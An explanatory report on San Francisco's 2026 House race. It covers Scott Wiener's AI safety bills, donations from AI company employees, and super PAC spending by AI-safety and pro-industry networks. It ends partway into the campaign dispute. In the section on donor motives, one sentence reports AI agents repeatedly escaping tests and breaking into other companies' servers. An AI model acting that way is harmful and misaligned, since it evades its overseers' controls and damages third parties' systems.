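# Scott Wiener's 2026 campaign for Congress and the money from AI donors

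## Scott Wiener, his AI bills and the race for Pelosi's seat

Scott Wiener, a Democratic California state senator, won San Francisco's seat in the US House of Representatives in November 2026. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, had held the seat since 1987. In the state legislature, Wiener wrote two bills on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence: SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. The bills made him well known among people who work on AI. Some of them donated to his campaign, and groups with AI funding spent money to help him win. During the campaign, people argued over how much of this money there was, where it came from and what it bought.

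Wiener grew up in New Jersey and made his career in San Francisco's local politics. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that he knocked on 15,000 doors between 2008 and 2010 on his way to winning a seat on the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. Miller, who covered his entry into the race for the news outlet CalMatters, wrote that he was best known for bills that speed up home building by creating exemptions from California's environmental laws, which opponents of new housing often use to delay it. In 2025 he also pushed a bill to allow taller apartment buildings near transit stops. Mission Local called him the godfather of the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, whose members want cities to permit far more homes. A software engineer who pays San Francisco rent may support him for his housing record rather than his AI bills, so a donor's job at an AI company is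 weak evidence of motive.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

Both bills dealt with "frontier" models, meaning the largest and most capable AI systems of their day. They went about it very differently.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set duties for AI developers that applied before anything had gone wrong. It covered developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further), if that work was itself very large and cost more than $10 million. The bill addressed "critical" harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

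Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that set out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The bill also required anyone who ran a large computing cluster to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

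Penalties were tied to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model that had just crossed the $100 million line, that was at most about $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one. Violators could also face damages and court orders.

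Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that a law aimed only at the biggest models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, to work out a better approach. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener based SB 53 partly on their recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

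The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is mostly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it measures and addresses catastrophic risks and whether it uses outside assessors. With each new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and it may not make false or misleading statements about any of this.

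| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost, plus large fine-tuning projects | Over 10²⁶ operations; the heavier duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | The company's own published framework |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
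| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Main penalty | 10 to 30 percent of training compute cost | Up to $1 million per violation |

A company complies with SB 53 if it honestly describes its safety effort, even a modest one, and then does what it described. The attorney general can seek a fine when a large developer fails to publish or report what the law requires, misleads the public or violates its own safety framework. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that could owe it.

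Earlier drafts of SB 53 required audits from 2030, allowed fines of up to $10 million and extended whistleblower protection beyond employees to contractors. Legislators removed all three late in the process to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The parts of SB 1047 that survived were a narrower form of whistleblower protection, incident reporting and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

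### Which companies took which side

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, at first offered to support SB 1047 only if legislators amended it. They adopted many of its suggestions, including removing a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division. On 21 August 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain of this. The company did not endorse the bill. Anthropic (2024) still disliked the attorney general's power to go to court before any harm had occurred, and thought the deadlines for reporting incidents were too short.

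Anthropic was plainer about SB 53, registering its support and commending Wiener by name. That support is in some tension with its position in 2024, when Amodei warned that transparency alone might let companies declare very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He asked for harder incentives, such as stronger liability. Apart from transparency, SB 53 adds little except modest fines. Anthropic also told the committee that the bill would formalise what it and several rivals already did, so the law required little new of it and held competitors to the same promises.

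OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opposed SB 1047 in a letter dated the same day as Amodei's. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should handle national security risks such as biological weapons, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and push engineers out of California. It endorsed the aim of developing frontier models safely.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had holdings in nearly 100 AI developers, fought hardest over the bill's details. In a letter of 2 August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would unconstitutionally burden commerce between states and would apply to startups. The draft then before the Assembly set no minimum cost for fine-tuning and required executives to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. Both points were reasonable objections at the time, but the version that passed set a $10 million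 minimum for fine-tuning and required a signed statement with no mention of perjury. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, still counted the firm among the bill's critics at the end of August, along with OpenAI and Y Combinator, and noted that all three had registered lobbyists working on the bill.

Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, had been organising founders against SB 1047 since June. According to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), Y Combinator and more than 130 founders signed a letter claiming that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Meta and Google also wrote to legislators to oppose the bill. Wiener answered Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz with a public letter about their "inaccurate, inflammatory statements", and told Fortune (2024) that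 he had not realised "how toxic the division is". Elon Musk publicly supported the bill, while Pelosi publicly opposed it.

The committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 does not list OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz or Y Combinator among the bill's registered supporters or opponents. That proves little about their views, since companies often leave opposition to trade groups. Two such groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill, and two others, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

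The later split among AI donors in national politics roughly followed the dispute over SB 1047. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which favours AI safety rules, while Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman became main funders of Leading the Future, which supports lighter regulation.

### The race

Wiener had wanted Pelosi's seat for years. He set up an exploratory committee in 2023, which let him raise money before he was formally a candidate, but he long insisted that he would wait for her to step aside. He launched his campaign on 22 October 2025 without waiting for her decision. Pelosi had promised to reveal her plans after a statewide special election on 4 November, and on 6 November she announced that she would retire. California held its primary, which puts candidates of all parties on one ballot and sends the top two to the general election, on 2 June 2026.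 Wiener won the general election on 3 November 2026.

Mission Local had little doubt that Wiener entered the race because of Saikat Chakrabarti, a wealthy former tech worker who had been chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Chakrabarti was already running from the left and urging Pelosi to step aside. Federal law does not limit what candidates spend on their own campaigns, and Wiener described Chakrabarti's resources as "effectively limitless". Connie Chan, a member of the Board of Supervisors whom Mission Local had mentioned as a possible heir to Pelosi's support, joined the race later.

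Wiener led with issues other than AI. Miller reported that he spent most of his launch video promising to fight President Donald Trump's agenda and defend San Francisco. Mission Local's profile from the following weeks covers housing, Israel and campaign money without mentioning AI. According to the profile, Wiener ruled out money from oil, payday lending, tobacco and private interests in prisons, a list that does not include AI companies.

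During the fight over SB 1047, Ghaffary reported, Wiener said that he would support national AI legislation, but that Congress had been slow to regulate technology and California had a responsibility to lead in the meantime. This was a general position rather than a programme for Congress. As a House member, he would be able to vote on federal legislation that could override SB 53, the AI law he wrote. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting.

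### How money reaches a House race

A person or company can spend money on a House race in three main ways, which differ in how much the public can see.

The candidate committee is the campaign's own account. In the 2026 elections, one person could give it $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Companies may not give to it from their own funds, so Anthropic could not donate to Wiener's committee, but its employees could. Once a donor's gifts pass $200, the committee must report the donor's name, occupation and employer to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports. The committee files these reports every quarter and again shortly before an election, and in the last weeks before an election it must report gifts of $1,000 or more within 48 hours. The employer information makes it possible to count gifts from AI workers, but the accuracy of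 the count depends on what donors write.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums, including money from companies, but may not give money to candidates. It pays for independent expenditures, which are ads and other spending that urge a vote for or against a candidate and are not coordinated with any campaign. It must report large expenditures within 48 hours, or within 24 hours near election day. It must also name donors who give more than $200, but only in its regular reports, so voters can see an ad weeks before they can learn who paid for it.

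Donors are least visible when they give through a 501(c)(4) group, a type of nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. It may do some election work as long as politics is not its main purpose. It must report its independent expenditures to the FEC, but it generally doesn't have to name its donors unless they gave for that kind of spending. If it gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC lists the nonprofit as the donor, and the public usually can't find out who originally gave the money. Election spending whose original donors are hidden is called dark money.

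Outside groups may spend without limit only if they stay independent of campaigns. When a group plans an advertisement with a campaign, the cost legally counts as a contribution to that campaign, which a super PAC may not make.

Door-to-door canvassing is now an exception. In March 2024 the FEC issued an advisory opinion (number 2024-01) telling a group called Texas Majority PAC that it could consult candidates about its canvassing scripts and leaflets, because these are not "public communications" under the FEC's coordination rules. Other groups may rely on the opinion only if their plans are materially the same. Under the opinion, a super PAC that backed Wiener could plan its door-knocking with his staff, but its television advertisements and mass mailings had to remain independent.

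## Direct donations to Wiener from employees of AI companies

Fifty-five employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave Wiener's candidate committee about $312,000 between January 2025 and June 2026, according to Mission Local's August 2026 analysis of FEC records. Anthropic employees gave nearly two thirds of the money.

| Employer | Donors | Total | Average per donor | Average as share of the $7,000 limit |
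|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | about $200,000 | $5,880 | 84% |
| OpenAI | 17 | about $93,000 | $5,470 | 78% |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | about $19,000 | $4,750 | 68% |
| All three | 55 | about $312,000 | $5,670 | 81% |

These figures come from the text of Mission Local's article. Its graphic shows $197,000 for Anthropic and apparently $86,000 for OpenAI, which is one maximum gift less than the text. A second count of the same FEC records is close to the first. Transformer's *Anthropic*, a page in the AI news site's tracker of political money, lists 69 gifts to Wiener worth $202,199 from 39 people, five more donors than Mission Local counted. Five of the 39 gave $500 each. Without them, the list has 34 people and $199,699, so Mission Local may have left out the smallest donors.

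Most of the Anthropic money came from people who gave the legal maximum. Twenty-five of the 39 donors gave $7,000 each (treating two entries under nearly identical names as one person), for a sum of $175,000, or 87 percent of the total. Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's alignment science team until May, is one of them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is not on the list.

Close to half of the money Anthropic staff gave Wiener came in the three months around the June primary. They had given a little over $110,000 by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

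### How much of the campaign's money this was

Wiener's committee (FEC number C00909283) had raised about $4.5 million by 30 June 2026. Mission Local (2026) reported over $4.4 million, while Gazetteer SF's *Saikat Chakrabarti is still pumping money into SF's left* (2026) gave a figure of $4.56 million from the FEC's website. Employees of the three companies gave about 7 percent of either total and made up about 1 percent of the 5,320 donors his campaign said it had.

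The $4.5 million total appears to include money Wiener raised before 2025, when the employee data starts. JNS's *Commanding fundraising lead for Scott Wiener in race to succeed Pelosi* counts his FEC total from 1 January 2023, the year he began raising money for a House race. ProPublica's *Scott Wiener Congressional Exploratory Committee* shows that he raised $931,820 in 2023, most of it by the end of June, months before he introduced SB 1047. If the $4.5 million includes that money, AI employees gave about 9 percent of what he raised from 2025 on, a higher share than their share of the full total.

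Transformer argued that such gifts could matter more than their size suggests. A super PAC has to guess what a campaign needs, while a candidate can spend a direct gift on staff, rallies or whichever message is working. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Transformer that candidates therefore want their own accounts full before they look for outside help. But Wiener was not short of direct donations, and without the $312,000 he would still have raised almost four times as much as Connie Chan by the end of June.

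AI employees' donations equal less than 2 percent of the spending to back Wiener. *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (Zhou and Gilman, 2026) reports at least $18 million in such spending over the whole race, including by outside groups. The employees' donations are also modest compared with what Wiener raised in the four days after 26 June, when people at San Francisco's Trans March confronted him and made him leave. In those four days, 1,070 people gave him more than $127,600, by his campaign's count, or about $119 each. That total is about two fifths of what the AI employees gave in a year and a half.

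### His rivals' fundraising

Saikat Chakrabarti paid for nearly all of his campaign himself. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, reported that by the end of March he had put in about $4.8 million and other donors had given about $360,000. Chan had raised more from donors than Chakrabarti had, although she started only in November 2025. By 13 May, according to Mission Local (2026), Chakrabarti had put in just under $10 million. That is about 32 times what the employees of AI companies gave Wiener.

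| Reports covering money up to | Wiener | Chan | Chakrabarti |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | nearly $3.5 million | about $456,000 | nearly $5.2 million, mostly his own |
| 13 May 2026 | about $3.9 million | about $650,000 | just under $10 million of his own |
| 30 June 2026 | about $4.5 million | nearly $1.1 million | out of the race |
| 30 September 2026 | $3 million more than Chan | $3 million less than Wiener | out of the race |

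(The May figures for Wiener and Chan are their June totals minus what each raised between 14 May and 30 June.)

Chan's fundraising picked up after Pelosi endorsed her about two weeks before the primary. An event Pelosi hosted in early July raised more than $100,000, according to Chan's campaign. Gilman and Zhou (2026) reported in *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant* that she raised more than Wiener from July through September, the last full quarter before the election. His overall fundraising lead shrank from about $3.4 million to $3 million. He had also spent far more by then, so the two candidates entered October with the same amount of cash despite Wiener's larger donors.

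### Why they gave

Alex Turner is the only donor to Wiener whose reasons Mission Local reported. Turner did safety research at Google DeepMind and resigned publicly in July 2026 over the company's AI contract with the Pentagon. He said he gave partly because no US law requires AI developers to report cybersecurity incidents to the federal government. "Congress should know about it," he said. He wanted a federal requirement similar to the one in SB 53, Wiener's state law, which makes large developers report serious safety incidents to California. Turner spoke after a month in which AI agents had repeatedly escaped from tests and broken into other companies' servers, but he had donated before those break-ins.

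The 54 other donors' gifts to other candidates are better evidence of their motives than one man's account. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote the RAISE Act, his state's AI safety law, and ran for a House seat there in 2026. Of the 39 Anthropic employees on Transformer's list of donors to Wiener, 29 also gave to Bores. Those 29 gave Wiener $176,700, or 87 percent of the money he received from Anthropic employees. Wiener's housing record and local ties would not explain their donations to Bores. AI policy is by far the most likely link, even if some of them also supported denser housing near train stations.

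The overlap between Wiener's and Bores's donors is weaker at OpenAI and much weaker at Google. Transformer's *OpenAI*, from earlier in the year, lists nine donors to Wiener, six of whom also gave to Bores. Transformer's list for Google as a whole has about 28 donors to Wiener, seven of whom also gave to Bores. Many of the rest gave $1,000 or less and look more like ordinary local donors who happen to work at a big technology company.

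Transformer suggested two further explanations for the scale of the giving. One is effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they will do the most good and has many followers among AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area. The other is pay, since staff at these companies often earn high six-figure sums and sometimes millions. The maximum gift to a candidate is 1 percent of salary for someone earning $700,000 a year.

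Transformer also found several public threads urging people to support particular candidates, including Wiener and Bores, and many posts about political giving on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. Employees of AI safety organisations outside the big companies gave directly to the two men as well. These organisations included the research groups Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which is Transformer's main donor. Transformer did not total these gifts, but they are in addition to the $312,000, so people concerned with AI safety gave Wiener more than the company figures alone show.

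Given the appeals, some donors probably acted on shared advice, which is common in politics. Neither Transformer nor Mission Local reported any sign that employers told their staff whom to support.

### OpenAI's staff and its president

Seventeen OpenAI employees gave to Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, a bill the company had opposed. Sixteen gave to Bores, even though OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded Leading the Future, which was trying to defeat him. Mission Local found no OpenAI employee whose giving matched Brockman's.

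Brockman's own $12.5 million for Leading the Future was about 134 times what the 17 employees gave Wiener. Seventeen people are also weak evidence of opinion in a company with thousands of employees, especially since many of OpenAI's largest donors seemed to work on AI safety, as Transformer noted. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, described the donors to Mission Local as a subset of workers with strong opinions, money to give and, presumably, secure jobs. Their skills are hard to replace, so they can disagree with their president in public records without much risk to their jobs.

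OpenAI's leaders also differed in their political giving. Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave $7,000 to Senator Mark Warner, who had introduced a bill to regulate AI. Employees gave Warner another $18,000.

At Anthropic, by contrast, staff and the chief executive supported the same side, and the company had supported SB 53, so it is harder to tell whether employees gave out of personal conviction or an interest in the company's success. Both companies told reporters that their employees give as private individuals. That is legally correct, since the gifts came from the employees' own money. In April, Anthropic did announce its own political committee, AnthroPAC, which employees fund voluntarily and which may give to candidates, but by late May it had not chosen any.

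### Errors and gaps in the records

Some donors' reported employers are wrong. Transformer found that $17,500 of gifts to various candidates listed one donor as an OpenAI employee, although that person had left for Anthropic in 2024. An error like that shifts money from one company's total to another's without changing the total for the industry.

Transformer's list of Google donors includes both an "Alexander Turner" and an "Alex Turner", each with $7,000 for Wiener. If they are the same person, the total is double the legal limit, so one entry may be a duplicate or a gift that the committee later had to return. Mission Local may have counted both entries, because it attributed at least half of the $19,000 from DeepMind to Turner. Removing $7,000 would cut the DeepMind figure by more than a third but leave the overall share at about 7 percent.

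The total depends more on which companies count as AI companies. The filings often don't separate DeepMind staff from other Google employees, who together gave Wiener $80,151. Counting all of them would raise the total to about $373,000, a little over 8 percent of his funds.

The wider figure probably includes people whose work has nothing to do with AI, since Transformer's list has a lawyer and an account manager on it and gives each person's job title but not their part of Google.

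Both counts also miss small gifts, though this gap is smaller. A single $50 gift from an Anthropic engineer, for example, would fall below the $200 threshold. The Center for American Women and Politics (CAWP) at Rutgers University found that small contributions made up only 4 percent of Wiener's funds, or roughly $170,000, against 13 percent of Chan's. Even if AI company staff had given all $170,000, which is hardly possible, their share of Wiener's funds would be only about 11 percent.

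A search by employer also misses people who make money from AI without working at one of the big developers. Garry Tan, for example, runs Y Combinator, which opposed SB 1047, yet KQED named him among the technology donors supporting Wiener in 2026. Wiener's AI bills make Tan's support hard to explain, and that support went well beyond the limit on individual donations to the candidate committee.

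## Outside spending: Public First Action, Abundant Future and Leading the Future

Tan was also a top donor to Abundant Future, a San Francisco super PAC that backed Wiener. Its biggest donor by far was Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules, which gave it $3.5 million in 2026. That is about 11 times what employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave Wiener's own committee. Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants lighter AI regulation, apparently spent nothing on the race, though it spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores in New York.

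### Public First Action and Anthropic's money

Two former members of the House, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action. When Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to the group in February, it listed the policies both organizations wanted: transparency rules for the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips, and regulation aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Both also opposed a federal override of state AI laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. Wiener was an obvious candidate for the group to support because he wrote SB 53, a transparency law that a federal override could nullify.

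Public First Action is tied to three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC works with both parties. On 30 June 2026 the group said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only once by then, in February. If the group's figure is right, other donors had given at least $60 million. As a nonprofit, the group did not have to name them.

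Anthropic says that none of its money could go to elections. Its February announcement described public education and policy work. In April, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that the company had earmarked the $20 million so that Public First Action could not use it to "influence federal elections". In July, Anthropic gave another $20 million and said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate. Transformer reasoned that the money Public First Action had by then passed to super PACs, at least $5.5 million, must have come from other, unnamed donors. By the same reasoning, the $3.5 million for Abundant Future would also have come from other donors.

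Outsiders cannot check this, because the nonprofit does not publish accounts that trace each gift. Restricted money can also help a group's election work indirectly. Anthropic's $40 million pays for education and policy work that other donors might otherwise have to fund. It also lets the group spend more on elections, since the group is not allowed to make politics its main purpose. Anthropic heavily funded Public First Action, but the evidence does not show that Anthropic paid for Wiener's mail.

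Some Anthropic staff gave election money under their own names, but to a different part of the network. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million of his own to Public First PAC in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Public First (2026) reported raising $4.9 million in the first half of the year. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that Public First sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC between April and June. Jobs and Democracy spent heavily on Bores. Abundant Future's money came from the nonprofit, so there is no sign that Amodei's million reached San Francisco.

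### The $500,000 gift before the primary

The super PAC Abundant Future registered with the FEC on 3 October 2025, according to its *Statement of Organization* (2025). Wiener launched his campaign 19 days later. Public First Action, a nonprofit, first gave to Abundant Future six months after it registered, on 13 April 2026, seven weeks before the primary. That $500,000 gift made up 48 percent of the $1,042,000 that the super PAC raised from January to 13 May, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026).

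By 13 May, Abundant Future had spent $487,266 on independent expenditures, all of it on mail about Saikat Chakrabarti, Wiener's wealthy rival on the left. CalMatters lists the spending as opposing Chakrabarti. From the end of March, the super PAC sent a new mailing every week or so, each costing about $70,000. Another mailing on 13 May, listed at $69,143 in its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), brought the total to $556,409.

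FEC forms record the cost of a mailing, the firm that produced it and the candidate it named, but not its text. They describe this mail only as "production, printing, data and postage", so they don't show whether any of it mentioned AI. A group that cares about AI doesn't need to mention it if another criticism of Chakrabarti would persuade more voters.

Abundant Future could have afforded this mail without Public First Action's $500,000 gift. On 13 May it had $577,564 in the bank and owed $69,143 for the latest mailing, which left about $508,000, slightly more than the gift. Without the gift, it would have run short for only a few days in early May, before another donor's $100,000 arrived. It may have ordered more mail because it knew the gift was coming, but it still had the equivalent of the gift to spend in the last three weeks before the primary.

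### The $3 million gift before the general election

On 13 October, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) cited a report by the Washington news outlet Punchbowl News that Public First Action had put another $3 million behind Wiener. Zhou noted that this might be more than all the money going to Connie Chan's own campaign.

The $3 million went to Abundant Future, a super PAC that had also received a gift from Public First Action in April. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which draws on FEC data, puts the two gifts at $3.5 million in total. The super PAC's official FEC profile, *Abundant Future*, shows how much the $3 million changed its finances.

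| | January to 13 May 2026 | October 2025 to about 14 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | $1,042,000 | $4,934,101 |
| From Public First Action | $500,000 (48%) | $3,500,000 (71%) |
| Independent expenditures | $487,266 | $3,307,776 |
| Cash at the end | $577,564 | $1,255,621 |

The profile's totals, as they stood on 24 November, probably run only to 14 October, because the last regular report due before then covered the period up to that date. They would therefore leave out the final three weeks of the campaign, for which Abundant Future still had $1.26 million in cash, less about $156,000 in unpaid bills.

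The profile's figure of $4.66 million in "individual contributions" can also mislead, because it includes money from organizations. The line on the FEC's form is for "Individuals/Persons Other Than Political Committees", and election law treats a nonprofit corporation as a person. Abundant Future entered the $500,000 from Public First Action on that line. With the $3 million counted the same way, actual people gave at most $1.16 million, about a quarter of the total.

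Abundant Future had spent more than half of the new $3 million gift by mid-October. It had spent $3.68 million since it was founded and had taken in $1.93 million from all other sources, including the April gift, so at least $1.74 million must have come from the new gift.

Nobody can match that money to particular ads, because a super PAC reports its income and its spending separately. On 25 August, Abundant Future reported spending $126,054 on mail supporting Wiener, which brought its general election total to $178,054. The much larger sums came later or in the last weeks of the primary. In late October, the Phoenix Project, a local group hostile to Wiener's tech backers, complained of "mountains" of money spent attacking Chan by mail, online and on the air. But the group's *The Astroturf Network’s Choice* does not tie those attacks to the $3 million.

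If each donor paid for a proportional share of Abundant Future's independent expenditures, Public First Action's share was about $2.3 million. This is the largest known contribution of AI policy money to Wiener's election. Transformer's tracker treats the gifts as indirect and leaves them out of its California total. That total, $2.01 million in AI-linked super PAC spending on House races, is smaller than the $3.5 million that went through Abundant Future.

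### The other donors and Families for an Affordable SF

Abundant Future's other large donors were mostly wealthy people in local technology and finance. The Intercept (2026) named Tan and Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, as two of the group's top donors. Legis1, a site that covers legislatures, reported that Larsen gave more than $100,000 and the Smart Justice California Action Fund gave about $250,000. The venture capitalist Michael Moritz gave $100,000 on 1 April.

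AI was probably not the main interest of most of these donors. The Intercept pointed out that Wiener opposed two proposed wealth taxes, one on California's billionaires and one on San Francisco's richest businesses, and that his position suited Larsen and Tan. Tan's company had fought Wiener's AI bill, SB 1047. Public First Action seems to have joined a local effort by donors who already had their own reasons to elect Wiener, rather than building one around his AI bills.

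Another super PAC, Families for an Affordable SF, worked much more closely with the campaign. It had raised over $500,000 by the end of March and spent more than $260,000, according to Gazetteer SF. The super PAC and the campaign paid some of the same people and planned their door-to-door canvassing together, which a 2024 FEC opinion permits. In October, Political Wire's *Democrat Is Pushing the Limits of Super PAC Coordination* (2026) quoted a Washington Sun report that they also shared a fundraising consultant, a pollster and a headquarters.

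Gilman (2026) reports in *Election Extra! Saikat Chakrabarti files illegal-coordination complaint about Scott Wiener PAC* that Chakrabarti filed an FEC complaint at the end of October accusing Wiener's campaign of illegally coordinating with a super PAC. The FEC often takes months or years to decide a complaint. Transformer's tracker shows no link between AI money and Families for an Affordable SF.

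### Leading the Future in San Francisco and New York

Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million by June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Its stated mission was to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and the people who support them, which gave it a strong motive to oppose Wiener, who wrote SB 1047.

Yet as of 27 November, Transformer's tracker listed no spending by the network in Wiener's district. Elsewhere in California, super PACs that Transformer classes as "pro-innovation", its label for groups like Leading the Future, spent $599,280 to support the Democrat Jimmy Panetta and $400,130 to support the Republican Jay Obernolte, both of whom won.

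The tracker is good evidence on this point because it collects the reports that super PACs must file soon after they spend money for or against a candidate. But Transformer's *About This Tracker* says the tracker covers a chosen list of committees, so it could miss money sent through an unfamiliar local group. It would also miss issue ads by Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, if the ads did not urge a vote for or against anyone.

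In New York's 12th district, Leading the Future used an affiliate called Think Big to campaign against Bores, whose record on AI was much like Wiener's.

| | Bores, New York's 12th district | Wiener, California's 11th district |
|---|---|---|
| State AI safety law | RAISE Act | SB 53 |
| Leading the Future's spending against him | $8.2 million | None found |
| Money from Public First's network | About $13 million | $3.5 million, through Abundant Future |
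| Result | Lost the primary on 23 June | Won on 3 November |

*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports the $8.2 million spent against Bores, which was 29 percent of the network's spending by mid-October. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that both networks together spent $21.3 million on Bores, which leaves about $13 million supporting him. Bores therefore had more AI money behind him than against him, and he still lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

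### Why Leading the Future may have stayed out

Public anger after the New York race is the best-supported explanation for the AI networks' reduced spending in the autumn. Sledge found that both networks cut back sharply after the primaries and put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had noticed how much voters disliked AI. An attack by AI investors might well have helped Wiener in San Francisco, where he was defending himself against the charge that he was too close to tech money.

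But this can't explain the primary, because San Francisco voted on 2 June, three weeks before New York. Leading the Future was already spending millions against Bores in May and could have done the same against Wiener.

A shortage of money doesn't explain it either. According to Axios, Leading the Future had $31.5 million left at the end of June, even after moving $20 million to two affiliates. Hashim and Irwin reported that the network still had over $20 million in October, although it took in nothing from July to September. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a $25 million donation after protests from his staff. Another major backer, the investor Ron Conway, regretted giving, according to a member of his staff. These setbacks may have made the network more cautious in the autumn, when it spent mostly on uncompetitive races, but they came too late to affect the primary.

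Wiener's opponents may have given industry groups little reason to attack him in either round. If he had lost in November, Chan would have taken the seat, and she also wanted to restrain AI. *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho, 2026) described their disagreement as one over how to do it, so an industry group had little to gain from replacing him with her. In the primary, attacks on Wiener would probably have helped Chan or Chakrabarti, who was running to his left.

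By the same argument, Leading the Future should have stayed out of New York, where it spent $8.2 million and Lasher won. It seems to have wanted, at least partly, to make an example of Bores. Newsday reported that Bores warned the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. A network that wanted to frighten legislators could have made the same example of Wiener no matter who won instead, so his rivals' views are at best part of the explanation.

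Shared donors are the most speculative explanation. Wiener had friends among the tech investors who disliked his AI bills, most clearly Tan, and Leading the Future might have hesitated to attack a candidate whom such people were paying to elect. The idea is plausible because Tan's firm and Andreessen Horowitz had been allies against SB 1047. But the backers of Leading the Future that Transformer named in April included Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman, Conway and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, and not Larsen, Tan or Moritz. No donor or official of Leading the Future is on record giving shared donors as a reason.

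## The dispute over AI money in the campaign, and how people voted

With Leading the Future apparently out of the race, nearly all the known AI money went to supporting Wiener, and his opponents made this a campaign issue. Chan's spokesman Ian Krager said in Gazetteer SF's *A parody Connie Chan chatbot is Scott Wiener’s newest tactic* (August 2026) that Wiener was "bought and paid for by Big AI".

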